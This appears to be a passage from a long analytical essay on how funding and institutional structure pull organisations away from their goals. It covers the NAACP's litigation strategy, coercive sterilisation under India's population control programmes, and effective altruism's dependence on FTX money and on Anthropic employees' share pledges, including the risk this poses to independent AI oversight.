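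Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that the drift Michels described was not inevitable, and they drew on earlier studies of movements to propose conditions under which an organisation would resist it. A group that demands a lot of its members and tries to change individuals depends less on outsiders' approval, so it has less reason to soften its goals. If the leaders are more radical than the members, rule by a few can make the organisation more radical, because apathetic members won't hold the leaders back.

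Zald and Ash also thought that a group's goals depend on its surroundings, including its rivals. One of the NAACP's rivals was the Communist-backed International Labor Defense. The two clashed over the Scottsboro case of 1931, in which Alabama tried nine Black teenagers on false charges of rape. Witt argues that the case forced the NAACP's lawyers to pay attention to mass politics and public opinion, which Margold's technical plan had neglected.

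### How an agenda moves

A group's agenda can shift even without a domineering donor or a self-serving official. Suppose a group's members give it $50,000 a year, and it spends all of it on campaign A, which its leaders think is most urgent. A foundation then offers another $100,000 a year that the group can spend only on campaign B. The leaders accept because they think B is worthwhile and refusing the money wouldn't help A. A's share of the budget falls from 100% to a third, although the leaders still think it matters more and spend as much on it as before.

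The next changes are harder to reverse. The group hires lawyers for B, and the director spends half her week supervising them and reporting to the foundation. When the board asks the staff for new ideas, most of the proposals are about B, because most of the staff work on it. B also produces victories that the group can show to other donors. As in the simulated drug research, where funding determined which methods newcomers learned, the group's work shifts toward B without anyone changing their mind about which campaign is more important.

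Witt calls the schools campaign "a path of least resistance", because Congress had rejected the bill against lynching, the Fund's support for unions had failed, and enough of its directors would pay for lawsuits about schools. The NAACP lobbied Congress again in the 1930s for a federal law against lynching, but by then, Francis writes, most of its resources were committed to the fight over schools.

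## The population control movement: altruistic experts and coercion

The people whom the population control movement tried to change had almost no say in it, whereas Black Americans could join the NAACP, and two of them, Johnson and White, ran it. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the movement's members urged people in poor countries to have fewer children. Many members hoped this would prevent famine, poverty and war. In India the campaign led to mass sterilisation, much of it under pressure or by force. The historian Matthew Connelly tells the story in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) and, more briefly, in *Controlling Passions* (2008).

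### Reasons for haste

After the Second World War, death rates in poor countries fell while birth rates stayed high, so their populations grew fast. In June 1952 a group of American researchers and administrators met to discuss the dangers of this growth. They backed the creation of the Population Council, which used money from the Rockefeller and Ford foundations to train researchers and advise governments. The International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), a league of national family planning associations, began the same year with the American campaigner Margaret Sanger as its president.

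Some members of the movement wanted to free women from unwanted pregnancies, while others were eugenicists who wanted people they considered inferior to have fewer children. Hugh Moore, who co-founded a lobbying group called the Population Crisis Committee, wrote that he was mainly interested in the use Communists made of hungry people, not in the humanitarian side of birth control. The movement was therefore never purely altruistic, although Connelly counts it among the great humanitarian ventures of the century.

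By the late 1960s the fear of famine had spread well beyond the movement. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote in four weeks, warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1969 World Bank president Robert McNamara compared population pressure to the threat of nuclear war. The newspaper Dawn reported that he also wanted governments to leave people the right to decide for themselves.

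Economists supplied another argument for acting quickly. Stephen Enke of the Rand Corporation calculated that paying poor people to accept sterilisation or an intrauterine device (IUD) would do 250 times as much for development as other aid. His method compared what a child would consume with what the child would later produce, and gave less weight to later years. Suppose a child consumes $100 a year more than they produce for 15 years, and then produces $100 a year more than they consume for 40 years. If all years count equally, the country gains $2,500. If each year of delay reduces the value by 3%, the gain is about $290. At 10%, it becomes a loss of about $530. The same birth can therefore count as a gain or a loss depending only on how much less weight the economist gives to later years.

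In 1965 one of Enke's studies reached President Lyndon Johnson and helped convince him to withhold food aid from India, despite the threat of famine. India, which already had a birth control programme, then agreed to pay people who accepted sterilisation or an IUD.

The sense of emergency also made slower remedies look useless. Researchers had known since the early twentieth century that women with schooling and jobs had fewer children, but educating girls takes years. Eugenicists also disliked this remedy because they wanted educated women to have more children. McNamara feared that people would die of hunger, so he said in 1969 that the World Bank would pay for health care only if it was closely tied to population control. Health care, he argued, usually lowered the death rate and so added to population growth.

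### Shared boards and shared money

In *Seeing beyond the State* (2006), Connelly uses the archives of foundations and UN agencies to describe how the movement's leaders sat on one another's boards and steered apparently independent organisations in the same direction. William Draper, a retired general, chaired the Population Crisis Committee and represented the IPPF. In 1967 he persuaded allies in Congress to reserve a growing share of the foreign aid budget for population control. The American aid agency, USAID, came to supply 40% of the IPPF's budget, and agreed to get the IPPF's approval before offering help with birth control to any government.

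Draper and John D. Rockefeller 3rd, the founder of the Population Council, also pressed the United Nations to do more. Rafael Salas, whom Rockefeller had recommended, became the first director of the UN Fund for Population Activities (UNFPA). Salas did not submit his rules to the UN's Economic and Social Council, because he feared that countries opposed to population control would limit his freedom.

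New national programmes often began in a similar way. Local doctors and civic leaders founded a family planning association with the IPPF's help. The Population Council then arranged an official invitation to send advisers, who proposed a government programme and promised foreign money for it. Once the government agreed, the movement could cite the decision as evidence that population control had wide support. A health minister who heard the same advice from the Population Council, the Ford Foundation, USAID and the UN might have thought these were four independent opinions, although the four bodies shared money, advisers and assumptions.

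Officials received money faster than they could spend it. In 1969 Congress raised USAID's family planning budget to $50 million, 20 times what it had been three years earlier. The agency's head complained that he could not spend that much, but Congress doubled it within two years. A Norwegian aid official recalled travelling with tens of millions of kroner that he had to find a way to spend.

The movement's structure also made it easy to avoid responsibility. In the 1950s Frederick Osborn of the Population Council expected some countries to rely on abortion and sterilisation. "We must be prepared to accept very different approaches from our own," he said. C. P. Blacker, a leader of the IPPF, thought some countries might need compulsory measures. Both could defend family planning as a human right while supporting governments that might not respect that right.

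### Targets and payments in India

Most programmes set targets for the number of "acceptors", people who agreed to use birth control. Suppose an Indian official has to deliver 1,000 sterilisations by the end of March and has delivered 600 by February. He can't make 400 more people want the operation in a month. But he can offer more cash, accept men too old to have more children, or ask the police to help, because each operation counts equally towards his target.

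A 1971 government study in the Indian state of Maharashtra found that almost 58% of women had pain after getting an IUD and 43% had severe bleeding. American volunteers in Bihar saw workers wipe the inserter on their saris between patients instead of sterilising it. The volunteers told Ford Foundation consultants, who advised them to concentrate on the targets. Women began refusing IUDs, and the device took nearly 20 years to regain its popularity.

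Foreign advisers recommended paying people up to a month's wages to accept sterilisation. In 1971, Kerala performed about 60,000 sterilisations in one month at a camp where the rewards were even higher. The number of volunteers rose and fell with the payments, and jumped when famine threatened. A study in Uttar Pradesh found that officials had systematically falsified the ages of men who had vasectomies, and that almost half of the men were over 50. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* therefore has good reason to stress that coercion began before the Emergency.

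### The Emergency

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, facing mass demonstrations, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, took charge of population control. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, Williams uses the archive of the later official inquiry to argue that the government wanted family planning to be a technical fix for poverty, which Indira Gandhi had promised to end.

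The health minister, Karan Singh, had once argued against relying on such fixes. A biography prepared by World Bank staff, in *Travel briefs, India 02* (1976), records one of his first statements in office: "Development is the best contraceptive". But in April 1976 he announced a policy based on the view that India could not wait for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate. The policy allowed states to pass laws for compulsory sterilisation. Singh seems to have set aside his earlier view because he decided there was no time to act on it, not because anybody had refuted it.

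After demolishing slums, the government told the residents that they could not build new homes unless they agreed to be sterilised. In several towns, police and soldiers fired on crowds to keep the sterilisation camps open. Before dawn on 6 November 1976, police surrounded the village of Uttawar in Haryana and rounded up about 400 men. The raid led to more than 800 sterilisations.

The next government set up an inquiry under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice. *Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, reproduces the inquiry's figures, which cover every state. The table gives the national totals and the figures for selected states.

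| | Operations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Operations, 1976–77 | Share of 1976–77 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Bihar | 165,531 | 300,000 | 680,000 | 227% |
| Andhra Pradesh | 165,163 | 400,000 | 741,713 | 185% |
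| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |

The number of operations tripled in a year, and a sudden change in what people wanted can't easily explain such a large increase. Some states performed several times as many as the central government had asked for, so its targets alone don't explain the excess either. Ambitious state leaders had reason to please Sanjay Gandhi, and he could see from the monthly figures who was trying hardest.

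The inquiry received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, or about one for every 6,000 operations over the two years. It also received 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people. Both figures are probably too low, since they include only reported cases. The official figures do not separate forced operations from voluntary ones, so nobody knows how many of the 10.8 million were forced.

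### What foreign funders knew

The funders knew about the coercion. A Swedish official acknowledged that stories of young, unmarried men being more or less dragged to the operation were true in far too many cases. He advised against compulsion but suggested that "civilized and gentle pressure should be used". In a talk on his book, *More or Less?* (2008), Connelly says that the World Bank and the IPPF increased their funding after they heard of clashes between protesters and the police and army. Sweden also decided to give more.

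McNamara visited India from 6 to 11 November 1976 (World Bank, 1976), so he arrived on the day of the Uttawar raid, though he is unlikely to have known about it. Before he left, his staff advised him in a brief to compliment Indira Gandhi on her emphasis on population, among other things. The rest of the brief dealt with economic policy, a dispute over river water and a possible import credit. McNamara wrote of the visit that India was "at long last" dealing with its population problem effectively.

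These officials were sincere as far as anyone can tell, and few stood to gain personally from vasectomies in Haryana. But they had spent a decade urging India to act faster, so admitting that the programme had become abusive would have meant admitting that their own advice had helped cause the abuse.

After Indira Gandhi lost power, McNamara gave much more attention than before to schooling, health and the position of women in a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1977. But he kept asking for money for family planning, and India Environment Portal's *McNamara shoots from the hip* quotes him years later praising the World Bank for doubling its financing of population projects.

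### The people who objected

Some early objections came from people the movement respected. At a planning meeting in 1956, the demographer Frank Lorimer argued that its members should do sound analysis and avoid political pressure and propaganda. Osborn disagreed, and asked whether Lorimer wished that Margaret Sanger had never been born. In 1969 Bernard Berelson, by then the Population Council's president, observed that programmes tended to move "from softer to harder methods". He doubted that coercion was ethical or would work, yet called for research on a method that would make whole populations infertile without their consent.

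Objections had more effect when the objector held some power. In 1972 Philippe de Seynes, a senior UN official, warned the secretary-general that the influence of Draper and other private individuals could seriously embarrass the UN. At his urging, the UN's own demographers took charge of preparing for the 1974 World Population Conference in Bucharest. The General Assembly made UNFPA answer to governments. At Bucharest, a coalition of states weakened the conference's plan further by insisting that development should come first. Rockefeller himself called for a reappraisal of the field and more attention to women. The same organisations still increased their support for India in 1976.

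Outside critics were easier to ignore because many had agendas. The Catholic Church opposed all artificial contraception, so a Catholic who warned about coercion could seem to be just looking for a better argument against contraception. But *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, which the Catholic magazine Commonweal published in 1976, raised a question that any supporter of contraception could have asked: how could a government force sterilisation on regions where it had not even offered voluntary services? The anthropologist Mahmood Mamdani had found a similar problem in the Punjab, where parents complained that family planners offered no help to childless couples and no other health care.

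Critics in India were the least likely to be heard. According to a factsheet by the government's Press Information Bureau, censors had to approve newspapers before publication from 26 June 1975, and the government held nearly 35,000 people in preventive detention without trial.

*Swimming?* (2008), the economist Lant Pritchett's slides for a debate on Connelly's book, distinguishes three possible explanations of what the movement did. These objections help to test two of them. One is that the movement's members absorbed the assumptions of their time, as fish do not notice the water they swim in. The other is that a committed few held beliefs that looked odd even then. The objections show that other views were available, some of them from the movement's own experts. But fear of population growth was also common among presidents, aid officials and the public, so the few did not have to overcome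 widespread scepticism.

### What voluntary family planning achieved

The strongest evidence in the movement's defence comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh where researchers had been recording births and deaths for years. In 1975 they began distributing pills and condoms door to door, with little follow-up. Contraceptive use rose at first but soon fell back. In October 1977 they began a different programme in about half of the villages. Trained local women visited married women about every two weeks, offered them a choice of methods and helped with side effects. The other villages had only the usual government services.

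Within about 18 months, the share of married women using contraception in the visited villages rose from about 7% to about 33%. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz later compared 141 villages and found that by 1982 fertility was about 15% lower in the visited ones, or about one child fewer for a woman who would otherwise have had six. The gap lasted until 1996. Women's health and earnings also improved, and more of their children survived.

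The researchers did not assign villages at random, but birth rates in the two areas had been similar before the programme. The later benefits are harder to interpret because the visited villages also got vaccines and other care for mothers and children. Pritchett objected that the programme was far too expensive per woman to be a model for poor countries. Even so, Matlab shows that many women wanted contraception and used it when someone offered it with proper care. The contrast with the 1975 attempt suggests the care mattered as much as the supplies.

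Other programmes in Bangladesh were harsher. *The shameful history of population control*, published by MercatorNet, an opinion site hostile to the movement, describes field workers who denied food to destitute women during a famine if the women did not help them meet sterilisation targets.

Connelly writes that studies attribute at most about a quarter of the worldwide fall in fertility since the 1950s to family planning programmes. Fertility also fell sharply in Brazil, Turkey and Algeria, which made little effort to reduce it. These findings count heavily against coercion, because they suggest that birth rates would have fallen a long way without it. They are consistent with Matlab, since people can want smaller families for reasons unrelated to a programme and still benefit from good services.

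A review excerpted in History News Network's *Matthew Connelly* calls Connelly's book useful but unbalanced. The reviewer accepts that population planners were inexcusably quiet about forced sterilisation, but argues that they learned from their mistakes and now save many lives. Both claims are consistent with the evidence. Many planners opposed force, but in 1976 the major funders did not make their funding conditional on ending it.

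### How the movement changed

Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Malkin concluded in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, a report for TIME, that sterilisation had done more than anything else to cost her the election. Connelly writes that Gandhi's Congress Party lost 141 of 142 seats in the states where sterilisations had risen most.

The number of sterilisations can't fully explain Congress's losses, however. It rose about fourfold in both Bihar and Andhra Pradesh, but Congress lost every seat in Bihar and won 41 of 42 in Andhra Pradesh. Voters in the north may have reacted to the force used there, or to the slum clearances and the arrests of popular leaders. Politicians learned to fear the subject, and the number of sterilisations fell below one million the following year.

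The election ended the campaign in India but did not change the international consensus. A few years later UNFPA and the IPPF helped China with its one-child policy, under which officials forced some women to have abortions. In 1983 China carried out about 20 million sterilisations. That year the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to the head of China's programme and Indira Gandhi.

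The loss of American money hurt more, but it did not encourage better policy. From 1984 President Ronald Reagan's government cut off funding to UNFPA and the IPPF, citing coercion in China. It also threatened to stop supporting any organisation that helped to make voluntary abortion available, so an organisation could lose its grant for offering women a choice as well as for coercing them.

Women inside and outside the organisations did more to change the organisations' purpose. According to Connelly, men made nearly all major policy decisions until the late 1970s. In the 1980s, women who had gained senior posts worked with feminist groups that opposed both forced sterilisation and forced childbearing. When Nafis Sadik succeeded Salas at UNFPA in 1987, she broadened its work to women's health and wellbeing. The reformers could also cite the old evidence about schooling, which showed that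 treating women better would lower birth rates anyway.

At the 1994 UN conference in Cairo, governments agreed to stop setting quotas for recruiting clients and to put reproductive rights, girls' education and the health of mothers and children first. They could still set national goals for population growth. The change mattered most in the clinic, where a nurse whose patient declined an operation after hearing the risks would now be doing her job rather than falling short of a quota.

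### Whether the movement lost its standing

No single body decided whether the movement still had the right to act for humanity. Indian voters punished the politicians who had carried out the sterilisations, but the UN later gave those politicians' leader a prize. The foreign funders never faced an election where they worked. Critics could cut the funders' money or take over their posts, but the people who had been sterilised could not.

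The movement's successors regained some trust by giving up the claim that an emergency entitled them to override people's wishes. They also gave women, whose bodies were at stake, much more influence over policy. These changes in what the organisations did and who ran them were far more convincing than a statement of good intentions would have been, because the movement had always had good intentions.

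Trust recovered unevenly. In 2008, family planning workers in India and Nigeria still met people who suspected a hidden agenda, and Connelly thinks the organisations made this worse by not being open about their past. Few Indian men would accept vasectomies after the Emergency. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* reports that by 2015–16 female sterilisation was at 36% and male sterilisation at 0.3%, though the operation is simpler and safer for men.

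India announced the end of its national targets in 1996. In November 2014, a surgeon and an assistant operated on about 140 women at sterilisation camps in the state of Chhattisgarh, and 15 of the women died afterwards. Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* reports that officials were still trying to meet targets, which they now called "expected levels of achievement".

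## Money from FTX and from Anthropic

The officials who ran population control programmes had more money than they could spend well, and effective altruists have had the same problem. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was paying for much of their new work. Now the founders and staff of Anthropic hold shares worth many times his fortune at its peak, and many of them plan to give away a large part.

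Money from FTX and money from Anthropic carry different risks for the people who take it. FTX was a fraud, so Bankman-Fried's grantees could lose their funding overnight, but few of them had any reason to study cryptocurrency exchanges. Anthropic's money is much safer because it comes from a working company with real customers, but some of the groups likely to receive it have the job of judging Anthropic.

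### Trust without results

In 2017, five years before FTX collapsed, former GiveWell employee Ben Hoffman argued in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* that the movement had first asked people to check its evidence and later asked for their trust. GiveWell published long explanations of why it recommended a few charities. Its offshoot Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made some grants that might take decades to show results. That same year, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, set up four funds for the public to give to, and employees of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy managed all four.

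Hoffman compared this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, so its growth looks like success. His point was about evidence, not theft. Suppose a fund raises $1 million because people respect its managers, and spends it on research that nobody can judge for ten years. The next year it raises $5 million by pointing to the 500 donors who already trust it. By the fourth year it is the largest fund in its field, though it still has no results.

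Some work does take that long to judge, and a donor who wants to prevent a future disaster has to rely on somebody. Hoffman's argument doesn't show that the trust was misplaced, but it explains why a newcomer should not have counted each trusting donor as independent evidence, since many were relying on one another. One of the managers, Nick Beckstead, ran two of the four funds and in 2022 took charge of Bankman-Fried's fund.

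### What the Future Fund promised and paid

Bankman-Fried had gone into finance after William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, suggested that he earn money to give it away. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

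By the end of June the Future Fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 69 came from an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications, and 168 came from an experiment in which the fund gave over 100 people their own budgets and let them recommend grants. FTX ran out of money in November, and the Future Fund's staff resigned, saying they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised.

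Some grantees had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, all the money it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The money had also changed what it took to get a grant. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), Abraham Rowe, a long-standing member of the movement, recalls that getting a project funded "required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". When another member objected that large areas of work had still been short of money, Rowe agreed that he had overgeneralised. The open call funded only about 4% of its applicants, which also suggests that he exaggerated. Standards are more likely to have slipped in the experiment with personal budgets, because a grant could begin with one person's enthusiasm for a friend's project.

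It also became harder to tell who was sincere. One reply to Rowe quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who observed that frugality had been a hard-to-fake signal of altruism but no longer worked as one. A talented person who mainly wants money won't apply to a charity that pays $35,000 a year, but will apply to one that pays $150,000 and has good reason to learn the movement's vocabulary first.

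Effective altruists openly criticised how Bankman-Fried's money was spent at the time, but they said much less in public about Bankman-Fried himself. Ben Kuhn warned in 2022 that free spending would attract grifters, and MacAskill wrote about the risks of extravagance that May. Bankman-Fried was willing to pay for some of the criticism, and his Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI.

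### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and staffed it largely with effective altruists. About half of them left in the spring of 2018 after a bitter dispute over how he ran it. TIME reported in March 2023 that some of them then told leaders of the movement that he was dishonest and careless with money. TIME also reported that MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, had all heard such concerns by 2019.

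None of the former employees had foreseen a crime on the scale of FTX, and they had no proof that Bankman-Fried had broken the law. Some leaders took the dispute for an ordinary quarrel at a young company, which was a reasonable guess, but they still had reason to worry. If 5% of founders like him are seriously dishonest, and 60% of the dishonest ones and 10% of the honest ones provoke accusations like these, then the accusations should raise the chance that he is dishonest from 5% to 24%. A leader could still think he was probably honest, but 24% is far too high a risk for a movement to take with its money and reputation.

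Some people kept quiet out of fear. Several of TIME's sources would not give their names because they worried about reprisals. Anyone who publicly accused Bankman-Fried in 2022 would have been attacking the person who paid many of their friends, with only an old dispute as evidence. Rowe had a milder worry about politics. Bankman-Fried's political fund spent more than $10 million that spring on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost the primary. Rowe drafted a post warning that one bad news story about the campaign could ruin the movement's reputation, but never published it.

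In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy for taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its part in the affair. It announced in 2024 that Mintz had found no evidence that its staff, trustees or project leaders had known of the fraud, but did not publish a full report. The finding addresses the accusation of complicity but doesn't explain why the earlier warnings had so little effect, which matters more for judging how the movement treats its donors.

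### Anthropic's flotation and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives an offer price of $83, an opening price of $111.50 and a closing price of $88.30 on 20 November. With about 13.4 billion shares, the company was worth $1.1 trillion at the offer price, $1.5 trillion at the opening price and $1.2 trillion at the closing price. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February.

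Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. In October the company also announced a Public Benefit Fund. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund will receive 5% of the shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

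Employees can pledge shares too, and the company matches their gifts. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that about half the staff take part and that all these commitments total roughly 20% of its shares. The table estimates the employees' part from that figure, at the price of $88.30.

| Commitment | Approximate share of the company | Approximate value | Who controls the giving |
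|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | 10% | $119 billion | Each co-founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $59 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matches | 5% | $59 billion | Mainly the employees |
| Total | 20% | $237 billion | |

Coefficient Giving, by comparison, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, on all its causes together.

Little of Anthropic's money can have reached charities yet. AsiaOne reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. Directors, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch lists further releases of 303 million shares each on 15 December and 5 January, 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February, and 1.7 billion after the annual results.

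Some may also change their minds. Many of Anthropic's staff have probably signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that the pledge is not legally binding. But an economic crash would hurt these donors' grantees less than FTX's collapse hurt its own. If Anthropic's shares fell by 90%, future gifts would shrink, but a charity would not have to return a gift of honestly earned money that it had already spent.

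Giving away the shares reduces what the founders can spend on themselves, but they still have a financial reason to favour the company, since each would keep about $4 billion at 20 November's price. They also have an altruistic reason to want it to grow. Suppose the baseline for the Public Benefit Fund is $1 trillion, so that its 5% is worth $50 billion. If the company's value rises to $1.5 trillion and the board adds 2 percentage points, the fund is worth $105 billion. A founder who cares only about the poor could therefore find it harder to support a rule that would slow Anthropic down.

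The founders are also keeping control of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that a special class of share lets them largely run it as long as enough of them stay. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep it to its mission. The pledges are therefore stronger evidence against the charge that the founders want money than against the charge that they want power.

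Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, describes a suspicious outsider's view that people who judge actions by their consequences can easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the general good. She also cites a former Anthropic employee who remembered being asked in his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before receiving any shares. Such a question would help a company hire generous people, but it would also favour candidates who already believed that Anthropic's success was good for the world, and those who could guess the right answer.

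### Who pays for AI safety now

For now, AI safety depends mostly on older money. Coefficient Giving gave about 70% of the main funders' total in 2025 and is growing fast. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff say they expect to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. An analysis on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, lists a grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and one of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another major donor, gave $34 million in its 2025 round, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

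Coefficient Giving says that it holds a concentrated share of the funding and that other donors could correct its blind spots. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* adds that people thinking separately in different organisations are more likely to spread their bets than the same people in one office. It also warns that a single dominant funder is a single point of failure, as FTX showed.

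Anthropic's staff could provide that second opinion, but they may not be independent enough. Many of them share assumptions, advisers and friends with the people who already make the grants. Coefficient Giving invites people who donate more than $250,000 a year to put money into funds that its staff manage. If most of Anthropic's donors accepted, AI safety would have far more donors but hardly any more people deciding where the money goes.

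The older money also has links to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, though AsiaOne reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The grantees of both funders have therefore depended on early investors in Anthropic, although the grants may have come from other parts of the donors' fortunes.

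Tallinn's priorities are also evidence against the simplest form of the worry. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists restricting AI among them, so his investment in Anthropic has not stopped him from paying for work that could cost the company money.

Organisations have different rules about such gifts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff when Transformer asked in March 2026. Transformer has its own stake in the matter, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

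### A loop with no designer

In March 2026, a member of the effective altruism community described how these gifts could weaken the oversight of AI companies without anyone intending it. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, and some of them joined AI companies, which became valuable and made them rich. These employees now give through channels that the movement built, and some of their money goes to organisations that evaluate their employers.

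On this argument, capture begins when a grantee can no longer publish findings that would hurt its donors, even if it currently has none. Suppose two groups test AI models, each with $10 million a year. One thinks Anthropic's models are safe enough to release with some extra precautions, and the other thinks the company should stop training new ones. A hundred Anthropic employees each decide sincerely where to give $500,000. If 80 of them choose the first group and five choose the second, the groups' budgets become $50 million and $12.5 million. As with the heart drugs, the field's output shifts although nobody has changed their mind. None of the hundred donors has a plan for the field, whereas Francis believes the Garland Fund steered a movement on purpose.

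The author admits that one step in the argument is weak. Donors always fund what they believe in, and Anthropic's staff may not all believe the same things, so some might fund the company's harshest critics. The author also names forces that could dilute the effect, including government institutes that test AI, European regulators, large foundations with no ties to effective altruism, and the funders' own conflict-of-interest rules. To make the argument testable, the author predicted what would happen within five years if it were right.

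The first prediction is that money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. This has not happened, mainly because Anthropic's staff have barely begun to sell their shares. But if all other donors gave $1.2 billion a year, Anthropic's donors could reach 40% by giving $800 million, which is less than 1% of the founders' pledge.

The second prediction is that organisations that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. So far the evidence consists of complaints. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder could also have turned the group down because it thought protests were a poor use of money. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a list of applicants with their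 positions on regulation and some measure of the quality of their work.

The author also expects METR's budget to grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds government or other non-industry money. METR's policy of turning down gifts that others accept makes slower growth more likely. If METR did fall behind, its scruples would be the reason, and the evaluators with the fewest scruples would do more of the testing.

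The author would admit to being wrong if, after five years, more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the organisations' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic. The funding condition is probably met today if Good Ventures counts as an outsider. But it would be odd to credit this to resistance by the grantees when most of the new donors still can't sell their shares.

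### Political spending

Anthropic's money has gone to politics sooner than to charity. Early in 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Transformer found that by March Anthropic employees had given another $401,250 to campaigns for four such candidates. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than he earned that year, largely to AI safety politics.

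Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, had more money than Anthropic's side. It began in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That opposition matters when comparing Anthropic's spending with Bankman-Fried's, because he spent over $10 million on a single primary when no comparable fund was spending against AI safety.

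Anthropic says it donated to draw attention to an urgent debate, and that it supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on "distillation attacks", in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. National security is a serious reason for both measures, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The company has ruled out political giving from the shares in its Public Benefit Fund, but it can still spend its other money on politics.

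Rowe finds this spending unsettling. In reply, Rohin Shah suggested that the AI safety community had created its own opposition by focusing so heavily on gaining influence. He asked why the industry had fought one California safety bill so fiercely while it barely discussed others that would have cost companies more. Mike Levine answered that companies never want regulation, so the opposition already existed and AI safety only activated it. Another participant thought that opponents would attack any movement whose ideas were gaining support among policymakers, regardless of how it had behaved.

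All three accounts predict that a successful movement will have enemies. They differ on what would happen to an equally successful movement that relied on public argument and avoided donors, appointments and campaigns. Shah's account implies that it would have met much less resistance. But such a movement might not have succeeded.

### Looking for corrupted people

Rowe doesn't accuse anyone at Anthropic of fraud, and thinks many of its staff are thoughtful and generous. He describes how the expected money was affecting him. He was leaving his job to start a charity focused on one narrow problem. By every comparison he and others had made on paper, this was the best thing he could do. Yet people around him kept hinting that he should move to San Francisco, and one told him he could multiply his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000 there. The jobs on offer there paid far more than he needed.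 When he imagined the same jobs without the money or the closeness to power, they lost all their appeal.

This is one man's account, and he says he may simply fit in less well than he used to. But his last step is a useful check for anyone. Someone drawn to a job for its good effects should still want it if it paid their present salary and nobody important worked there.

Nick Laing, who works in health care in Uganda, replied that people in the movement trusted those gaining money and power from shares not to be influenced by them. Ben West answered that he knew of few people whom AI money had changed, and that he found the usual examples unconvincing. He thought Brockman had wanted to make a profit from the start, and that the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, already had unusual opinions. The most common story he had heard among people who regretted working on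 AI capabilities was that they had disagreed with their bosses but thought leaving would be worse.

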